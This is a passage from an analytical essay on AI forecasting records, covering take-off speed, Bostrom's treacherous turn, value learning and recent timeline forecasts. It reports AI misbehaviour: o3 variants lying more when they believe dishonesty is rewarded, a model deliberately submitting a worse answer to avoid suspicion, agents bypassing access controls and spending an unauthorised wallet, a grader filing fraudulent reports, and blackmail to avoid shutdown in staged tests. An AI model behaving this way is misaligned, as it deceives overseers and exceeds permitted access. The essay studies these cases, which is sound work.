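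Hanson's reason looks weak now, because training one large network improves hundreds of skills at once. His conclusion has held up better, because no single company has left the others behind. If Bengio's wall exists, it isn't at the human level in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. As for effort, a note to *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at more than twenty times its 2012 level. People made that increase, so it happened without any crossover.

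Bostrom called a take-off fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* reconstruct his argument as giving "minutes to years" for each of two stages, from human level to crossover and from crossover to superintelligence. The take-off is timed from when a machine reaches human level. Anyone who thinks that happened in 2023 has to count the fast version as false, but if it hasn't happened, none of the three can be judged yet. One participant in the discussion thought the chapter's case for a faster take-off was weak, because the sources of sudden improvement it listed, such as spare hardware that better software could exploit, could each be used only once.

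### One project or several

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for complete world domination. He argued that a project could gain one if its AI took off before any rival's did. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes his related argument that a slower take-off makes it more likely that several powers will share the outcome.

Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) discussed how big a lead would have to be to prove decisive. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even then the team would have only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the reverse. But he agreed with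 Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive lead, especially if it took the world by surprise.

The required increase has shrunk since then. A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute by late 2026, so its annual spending would have to grow about 250-fold to reach that total, which is still an enormous increase. At least two competitors have comparable resources.

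In 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and they can choose between products from rival companies. When Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November, OpenAI followed with its own. Most readers of *Superintelligence* came away with a very different picture, of one team testing one machine in a sealed laboratory. Bostrom's text was closer to what happened. The passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes AI spreading through industry for years, with accidents involving driverless lorries and military drones, before anybody builds the dangerous system. Bostrom also gave a chapter to worlds with many competing powers. But he didn't foresee that companies would sell their most general systems to the public at every stage, which gives outsiders far more chances to notice problems.

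Competition doesn't disprove the claim about a decisive lead, either. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical cases to argue that a leader could win even if progress was gradual. Nobody has such a lead in 2026, but the claim remains open.

### Good behaviour in weak systems

Bostrom's most famous idea is the "treacherous turn". A weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. In his example, the AI's goal is to please the project's sponsor. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please the sponsor more reliably, and it hides this plan until nobody can interfere. Meanwhile, people would have concluded from years of experience that smarter systems are safer.

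Years of good behaviour can't refute this, because a trustworthy AI and a patient treacherous one would both behave well. But researchers can test whether a system's good behaviour depends on what it expects to be rewarded for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did so with OpenAI's model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions from early and late in a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. The documents for one copy described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, while those for the other copy reversed these preferences. Each copy attempted coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

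| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model was more honest than the early one when honesty appeared to benefit it, and much less honest when honesty appeared to work against it. Somebody who had tested only the first condition would have wrongly concluded that training was making the model safer, which is a small-scale example of the trap Bostrom described.

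It is still far from a treacherous turn, because the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked, and trying to get a good mark is not the same as trying to get power. But Højmark and colleagues cite a case of concealment from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

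Real incidents have been clumsier. After one in July involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six under its new disclosure framework in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October. One agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it to finish its task. Both had written down doubts about whether this was ethical or allowed but carried on, the second reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

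These agents misbehaved while they were still weak and left a written record of it, so they don't fit the pattern of good behaviour followed by a sudden strike. They are closer to Wiener's machine, which pursues victory regardless of the consequences. Bengio, who had doubted in 2015 that AI would far surpass people, gave an explanation in September 2026 that Wiener would have recognised: a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. Wiener had also warned, in a 1960 article in *Science*, that people might be too slow to control machines that act faster than they do. Most of OpenAI's incidents happened in May or June, and the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

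Nobody can calculate a rate from such reports, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider catalogue with the same limitation, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. Staged tests need caution for a different reason. In the best-known test, models blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point of the exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers.

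### Knowing human values and acting on them

Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer has to define happiness, then define the words in the definition, and so on down to operations on a computer's memory. Bostrom thought this was practically hopeless and spent a chapter on alternatives, including having the machine learn values.

In the review quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, Ernest Davis considered it a serious flaw that Bostrom's book took for granted that engineers would solve computer vision and everything else, yet treated ethics as almost impossible. Davis thought that understanding ordinary morality would be "one of the easier problems facing AI", and that an AI skilled at manipulating people would need to understand it anyway. He proposed choosing some admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously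 disapproved of. He was right about understanding, since language models learned ordinary morality from the same text as everything else. But he also found it hard to see why an AI that understood morality would be difficult to make moral, and people still disagree about that.

The argument restarted after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) thought the model's behaviour should make Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, more hopeful. He accepted that they had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, but said they had described two difficulties: writing down a usable account of what people value, and getting a machine to care about it. GPT-4 seemed to have nearly removed the first, because it could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about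 as sensibly as an ordinary person, and it usually did what people meant.

Barnett had good evidence that the institute's researchers once took the first difficulty seriously. Yudkowsky wrote a parable in which someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because Mickey had told it to fill a cauldron, and called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI.

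In Barnett's summary, the three replied that he had misunderstood them. They said the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4's answers didn't show that it did. Older texts also support them. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky described the problem as building superintelligences that "want" good outcomes. Bostrom had written that an AI might implant electrodes even though it fully understood that its programmers didn't mean that, because its goal was happiness, not what they had meant by it.

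Barnett is right about the first difficulty, but the second remains, as the reply argues. Bensinger has partly conceded the point, saying that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, which was a badly wrong forecast of the order in which AI would gain abilities.

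Barnett suggested using a future model's judgement as the measure of what is good. The hospital case showed a weakness in this solution. OpenAI was already using one model to grade another, and the grader marked some responses incorrect and others correct without consistently flagging the break-in. In October, another of the company's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. A judge as good as an ordinary person may be adequate for ordinary requests, but not when a more capable system is searching for anything the judge will accept.

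The best evidence on the second difficulty comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which began with models that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well as the best set of direct examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

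This counts against the strongest pessimism, because a model that had only learned which answers score well on blackmail tests shouldn't have learned to pass them from giving advice. But the direct examples improved the test scores without improving the results of separate audits, so they made misbehaviour harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues also worked with older models and invented situations. A model that seeks approval and recognises a test would pass too, which is the worry that the experiment on o3 raises.

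### What could be graded early in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's main forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They didn't say when. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the forecast hasn't been tested. People could only ever record it as false, because no one would survive to record it as true.

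Some steps in the argument can be tested sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a machine to succeed at long, hard tasks will make it pursue goals stubbornly and work round obstacles. OpenAI described the model in the hospital case as "highly persistent", which fits this claim. A proper test would measure how often successive models overstep their permissions on a fixed set of tasks, because a growing list of incidents may only mean that people are using more agents.

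They also argue that developers won't get the goals they train for. The o3 results support this claim, and the results from *Teaching Claude Why* partly count against it. If training on advice and reasons keeps carrying over to new situations as models become much more capable, this part of the book will look too pessimistic. If that training works on each new model's tests but not in audits or in use, the claim will look more accurate. A third claim, that nobody can read a model's goals from its weights, is the easiest to check, because one team can train a hidden goal into a model and challenge others to find it.

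None of these tests covers the most important step, from systems too weak to take over to the first one strong enough to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods that work on the weaker systems will fail on that one, and that people won't get a second try. Success with weak systems therefore can't refute their view, although they can cite failures with weak systems as support for it. A reader who wants to be fair to both sides can ask them which results would make them less worried, and write down the answer before the results come in.

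## How to use the record on today's forecasts

A forecast that AI will put most accountants out of work by 2032 contains at least five claims. Enough affordable computing has to exist by then (hardware), and developers have to know how to build the system (method). The system has to be good at accounting (ability), firms have to choose it over their staff (adoption), and the accountants they replace have to be unable to find other accounting work (consequence). Past forecasters made different mistakes about each of these, so no single correction will fix the whole forecast.

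A reader can adjust such a forecast in five steps:

1. Split it into the five parts.
2. Find out which parts the author has evidence for.
3. For each part, choose a reference class, meaning a set of past forecasts about similar things, and multiply the predicted wait by the lateness factor of that class.
4. Widen the range by also trying the lowest and highest factors in the class.
5. Name something that should happen within about a year if the forecast is on course, and decide in advance how much its absence would change the estimate.

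The second step is often the most useful. If the author's evidence is that AI passes accountancy exams, it supports only the claim about ability. Luu found that weak futurists applied one good idea to subjects they didn't know, and an author who has evidence for one part but gives dates for all five is making the same mistake. Brooks says he almost made it on the last day of 2017, when Bitcoin was above $12,000. He nearly published a date for its fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

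The third step combines the five factors into a date, and multiplying them together would be a mistake. Hardware, methods and abilities can advance at the same time, so the machine is ready when the slowest of the three is. Adoption and consequences mostly come afterwards, so their delays are added to that date. If the computing is due in 2027, a good enough system is due in 2029, and firms need five years to switch, the forecast is for 2034.

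| Part | How earlier forecasts did | What to check in a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Good when they extended a steady trend, poor when they needed the trend to speed up | The growth rate the date requires |
| Method | Poor, especially when the author was selling the method | Whether the method already works on something similar |
| Ability | Too early for robots, lately too late for mathematics | Whether anyone can check the machine's answers quickly |
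| Adoption | Often too early, because people kept their habits | Who has to change what they do |
| Consequence | Poor, with mass unemployment forecast repeatedly | What people would do in response |

### Recent forecasts and their errors

The lateness factors of the old forecasts range from 0.2 to nearly 7, so a reader can justify almost any date by choosing which old forecast to use as a precedent. Recent forecasts are a better starting point for questions about language models, and most of their errors, unlike Simon's, have been in predicting progress too late.

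Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term political questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six months would have done well.

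Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but it had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. AI has since solved one, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of that kind. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected it much sooner, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

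Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one, in case the new one didn't last. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, even though it looks like almost no progress.

Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem, and they also show that the subject of the question matters a lot. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys that Grace ran with the same wording, in 2016 and 2022. In the first, 352 experts predicted dates for 32 milestones, and by early 2023 their predictions had proved too early for six and too late for six. In the second, nine milestones had come sooner than predicted and none later. Some of the nine had already happened when the experts answered. ChatGPT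 reached another five within about three months, though the experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date was three years later in the second. If the event happens a few months after the second survey, someone who answered "six years" both times will look accurate in the first survey and badly wrong in the second.

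| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Lateness factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: AI folds laundry as well as the best people | 5 years | More than 10 years | At least 2 |
| 2016 survey: AI proves theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 50 years | About 10 years | 0.2 |
| 2022 survey: the same theorems | 15 years | About 4 years | 0.3 |
| 2024 survey: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | 29 years | Under 2 years | Less than 0.1 |
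| August 2025: AI scores 97 per cent on FrontierMath | 5 years | About 1 year, for 94 per cent | 0.2 |

On the same day, the same experts gave dates that were far too early for laundry and far too late for theorems, so "recent forecasts" is too broad a reference class. The laundry forecasts are the right comparison for a forecast about a household robot, however quickly AI is progressing in mathematics.

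The forecasters in a 2025 survey did better, partly because they were looking only a year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of them newsletter readers and social media followers who already expected machine minds soon. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual figure was 40.7. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a test of fixing software and 20 points too low on a test of breaking into computers. They did much worse on questions other than benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They thought 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real figure.

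Three of the questions asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in acting autonomously. The median answers were 60, 30 and 65 per cent. All three ratings went up, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters harshly, but this group's skill at predicting test scores evidently didn't extend to predicting their consequences.

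The forecasts from the largest recent attempt at long-range forecasting can't be judged yet. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months arguing over their answers and earned rewards for accuracy and good reasons. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI was 2060, with a 90 per cent range of 2035 to 2120, while the experts' median was 2046. To count as advanced, a single system had to pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner. The superforecasters also gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would declare by 2030 that human-level AI existed. If a system passes the four tests before 2035, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' range.

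Their answers didn't always fit together, though. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100 was 3 per cent. Their median for the same event before 2070 was 3.8 per cent. The probability can't be higher for the earlier date, because anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100. In the 2016 survey, the experts' median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question was about every occupation. Because the wording moved the date by 77 years, either date needs a very wide range around it.

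### A scenario with a speed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for adjusting dates than most forecasts, which are either right or wrong on the day. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, and describes the next few years in detail, with numbers for revenue, benchmark scores and computing power. In the story, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

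AI 2027 has so many dated numbers that Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, can measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each number a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For instance, the scenario had OpenAI worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. Across all categories, the pace by the end of 2025 was about 0.65, which Lifland and Kokotajlo revised to about 0.75 in July 2026 as more data came in.

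The lateness factor is 1 divided by the pace. At a pace of 75 per cent, the factor is 1.33, so a 24-month wait becomes 32 months.

Grading your own scenario leaves room for choices, and Lifland and Kokotajlo disclose theirs. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75 per cent at the first grading. They preferred a lower figure, averaged by category, so that several predictions about the same thing would not count several times. For the length of programming task that AI can handle, they report progress at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast they had meant to publish, but 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they did publish, which contained an error. A grader who judges Moravec by what he printed should likewise use 0.66.

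The pace may also change. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. One of the slowest measures was how much AI was speeding up AI research, which drives the second half of the story. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent.

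Either research accelerated sharply, or one of the two measurements is badly wrong. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.1, AI would hardly be speeding up research. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

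Kokotajlo has an older scenario that readers can check in full. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote an essay describing each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, a shift from making models bigger to letting them work for longer, groups of AI agents that check one another's work, and American limits on chip sales to China, though the limits came two years earlier than he expected. He also correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have raised economic growth.

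His forecasts were very good on AI's abilities, good on methods except for the role of games, and poor on political consequences. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological worlds by 2026, which mostly hasn't happened. He also expected new chip factories too soon, and thought developers would make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, when they actually used programming, mathematics and web research. He told Collier that he had also predicted there would be no self-driving cars, which was too cautious, since Waymo now runs driverless taxis.

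Kokotajlo's 2021 essay gives him one of the best records of any AI forecaster, but people are reading it in 2026 because it turned out well. Nobody has collected all the scenarios written in 2021 and graded them together. Kokotajlo thinks *AI 2027* is harder to get right because it covers more technological change in fewer years.

### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the dates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added, "We may totally fail at this goal." The announcement describes a plan with deadlines, but many people treat it as a forecast, and it is specific enough to adjust using the record.

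OpenAI's forecast of an AI researcher first needs a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an AI research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher, according to Fortune (2026), would be able to set its own research questions. A fair test might give the system only a broad aim, such as making training cheaper, and let it choose the questions, run the experiments and write up the results, with people supervising for safety. The system would pass if outside experts, not knowing who had done the work, rated it as highly as the work of a typical human researcher at OpenAI. OpenAI could reasonably object to using outside experts, since much of its research is secret, but without them the company would be judging its own work.

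The five parts of the forecast have very uneven support:

- **Hardware.** OpenAI already runs thousands of agents at once. In mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own. There is no sign that the date requires computing power to grow faster than it has been growing.
- **Method.** Agents trained by reinforcement learning already do part of the job. Nobody knows whether the same training will teach them to choose good questions.
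- **Ability.** Agents are improving quickly on tasks that somebody has defined for them. They do very little of the high-level planning.
- **Adoption.** The users are the people who build the system, so this part should be quick. The main risk is a deliberate halt. In July, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release.
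- **Consequence.** The goal doesn't depend on one. A claim that the automated researcher would then produce superintelligence would be a separate forecast.

Altman's date was 29 months away when he announced it. The table multiplies those 29 months by lateness factors from six different sources.

| Reference class | Factor | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The August 2025 forecast for FrontierMath | 0.2 | 6 | April 2026 |
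| AI-driven research speed-up, five months ahead of the 2027 scenario | 0.8 | 23 | September 2027 |
| OpenAI's goal for the research intern | 1 | 29 | March 2028 |
| All measured quantities in the 2027 scenario, at 75 per cent pace | 1.33 | 39 | January 2029 |
| Company leaders' six-month promises, at their slowest | 3 | 87 | January 2033 |
| Simon and Newell's chess forecast | 3.9 | 113 | March 2035 |

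The first date has passed without an automated researcher, so we can rule out that row. Thirteen of the 29 months have passed, which rules out any factor below about 0.45. FrontierMath was also a poor comparison, because people chose its problems in advance, while OpenAI wants a system that finds its own problems.

The remaining dates are seven and a half years apart. The chess forecast deserves the least weight, because programs in 1958 could barely finish a game, whereas agents already do a good deal of OpenAI's research work. The factor of 3 comes from promises about the next six months, and a one-year delay on those doesn't mean that a promise of two and a half years will slip by five. But the promises do come from a relevant group, executives describing their own products.

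The intern's factor of 1 looks like the best comparison, since it comes from the same company and the same announcement and involves nearly the same technology. OpenAI said on 6 September that it had met the goal on time. But OpenAI was grading itself, and by its own figures, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The phrase "under human direction" allows for that, but before calling the goal met, a grader as strict as Luu might still ask how often the intern finishes a task lasting several days.

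That leaves September 2027 and January 2029 as the most relevant dates. The later one is the better central estimate because choosing what to study is the part of the job with the least measured progress, and earlier forecasters usually went wrong on the unmeasured parts. The range should run from late 2027 into the mid-2030s. Lifland and colleagues would call this too slow. They now think 2027 will probably bring a stronger AI, such that a company would rather have it and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down, and an adjusted date for OpenAI needs the same assumption.

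OpenAI publishes a figure that readers can use to track the early milestone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13 per cent in March. At that rate, about 3 points a month, the figure would reach 60 per cent by June 2027. If it is still below 45 per cent then, a reader should move the central date into the 2030s. If it is above 75 per cent, September 2027 starts to look more likely than January 2029. As the agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down.

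It also measures only tasks that people have already defined. Kapoor and colleagues' planned repeat of their open-ended research test would better indicate whether agents can choose their own questions. If expert reviewers accept even a few of the agents' papers this time, that will be the first good evidence for the weakest part of OpenAI's forecast.

### Are the old books a fair guide?

People disagree about whether to include Simon's forecast in the table. Those who would include it point out that every generation of AI researchers has had impressive demonstrations and has believed that it was different. Brooks, who has worked in the field for 50 years, thinks people confuse the speed of research with the much slower speed at which technology spreads and changes the economy. Many readers thought his 2018 forecasts were very pessimistic, but by his own grading they were slightly too optimistic.

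People who would leave the record out argue that today's forecasters are doing something different. Simon had no graph of progress towards general intelligence, and nobody could mark even his chess forecast wrong for ten years. Forecasters now extend trends that others measure, and they find out within months if they are wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her 14 January forecasts for the year already felt much too conservative in February. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in one quarter, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes asking the same panel a question about long-term dates again after less than a year.

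Each side has something awkward to explain. The claim that promises about AI always fail is hard to reconcile with so many forecasts since 2022 that expected progress later than it came. The objection that benchmarks aren't the real world doesn't apply to revenue, which comes from paying customers. Even very bullish forecasters underestimated it by nearly half in 2025. Collier, who describes herself as a sensible moderate by instinct, admits that the wild optimists have the better recent record on AI and that this makes her nervous.

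The other side has to explain why a measured trend should lead to a machine mind this time. Moravec's measured trend also held, but his robots didn't arrive with the computers. The present trends mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The measurements are also getting worse as the models get better. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR could say only that it could handle programming tasks of somewhere between 5 and 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

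Quick feedback also has limits. In Epoch's review, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about what the scores would lead to, and another year of scores won't settle that. Eighteen months of surprises is also a small sample. A reference class of forecasts only from a period of unusually fast progress could mislead readers as badly as one of forecasts only from Simon and his peers.

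Where somebody has measured steady progress in an ability, recent forecasts are a better guide than the old books, and they suggest moving dates earlier or leaving them alone. Where nobody has, as with choosing research questions or working in a stranger's kitchen, today's forecasters have little more to go on than Simon did. The old books are still the best evidence on consequences, because recent forecasts of mass unemployment haven't had time to succeed or fail. A reader could therefore accept that AI will be able to do most accounting well before 2032 and still bet that most accountants will have jobs that year.
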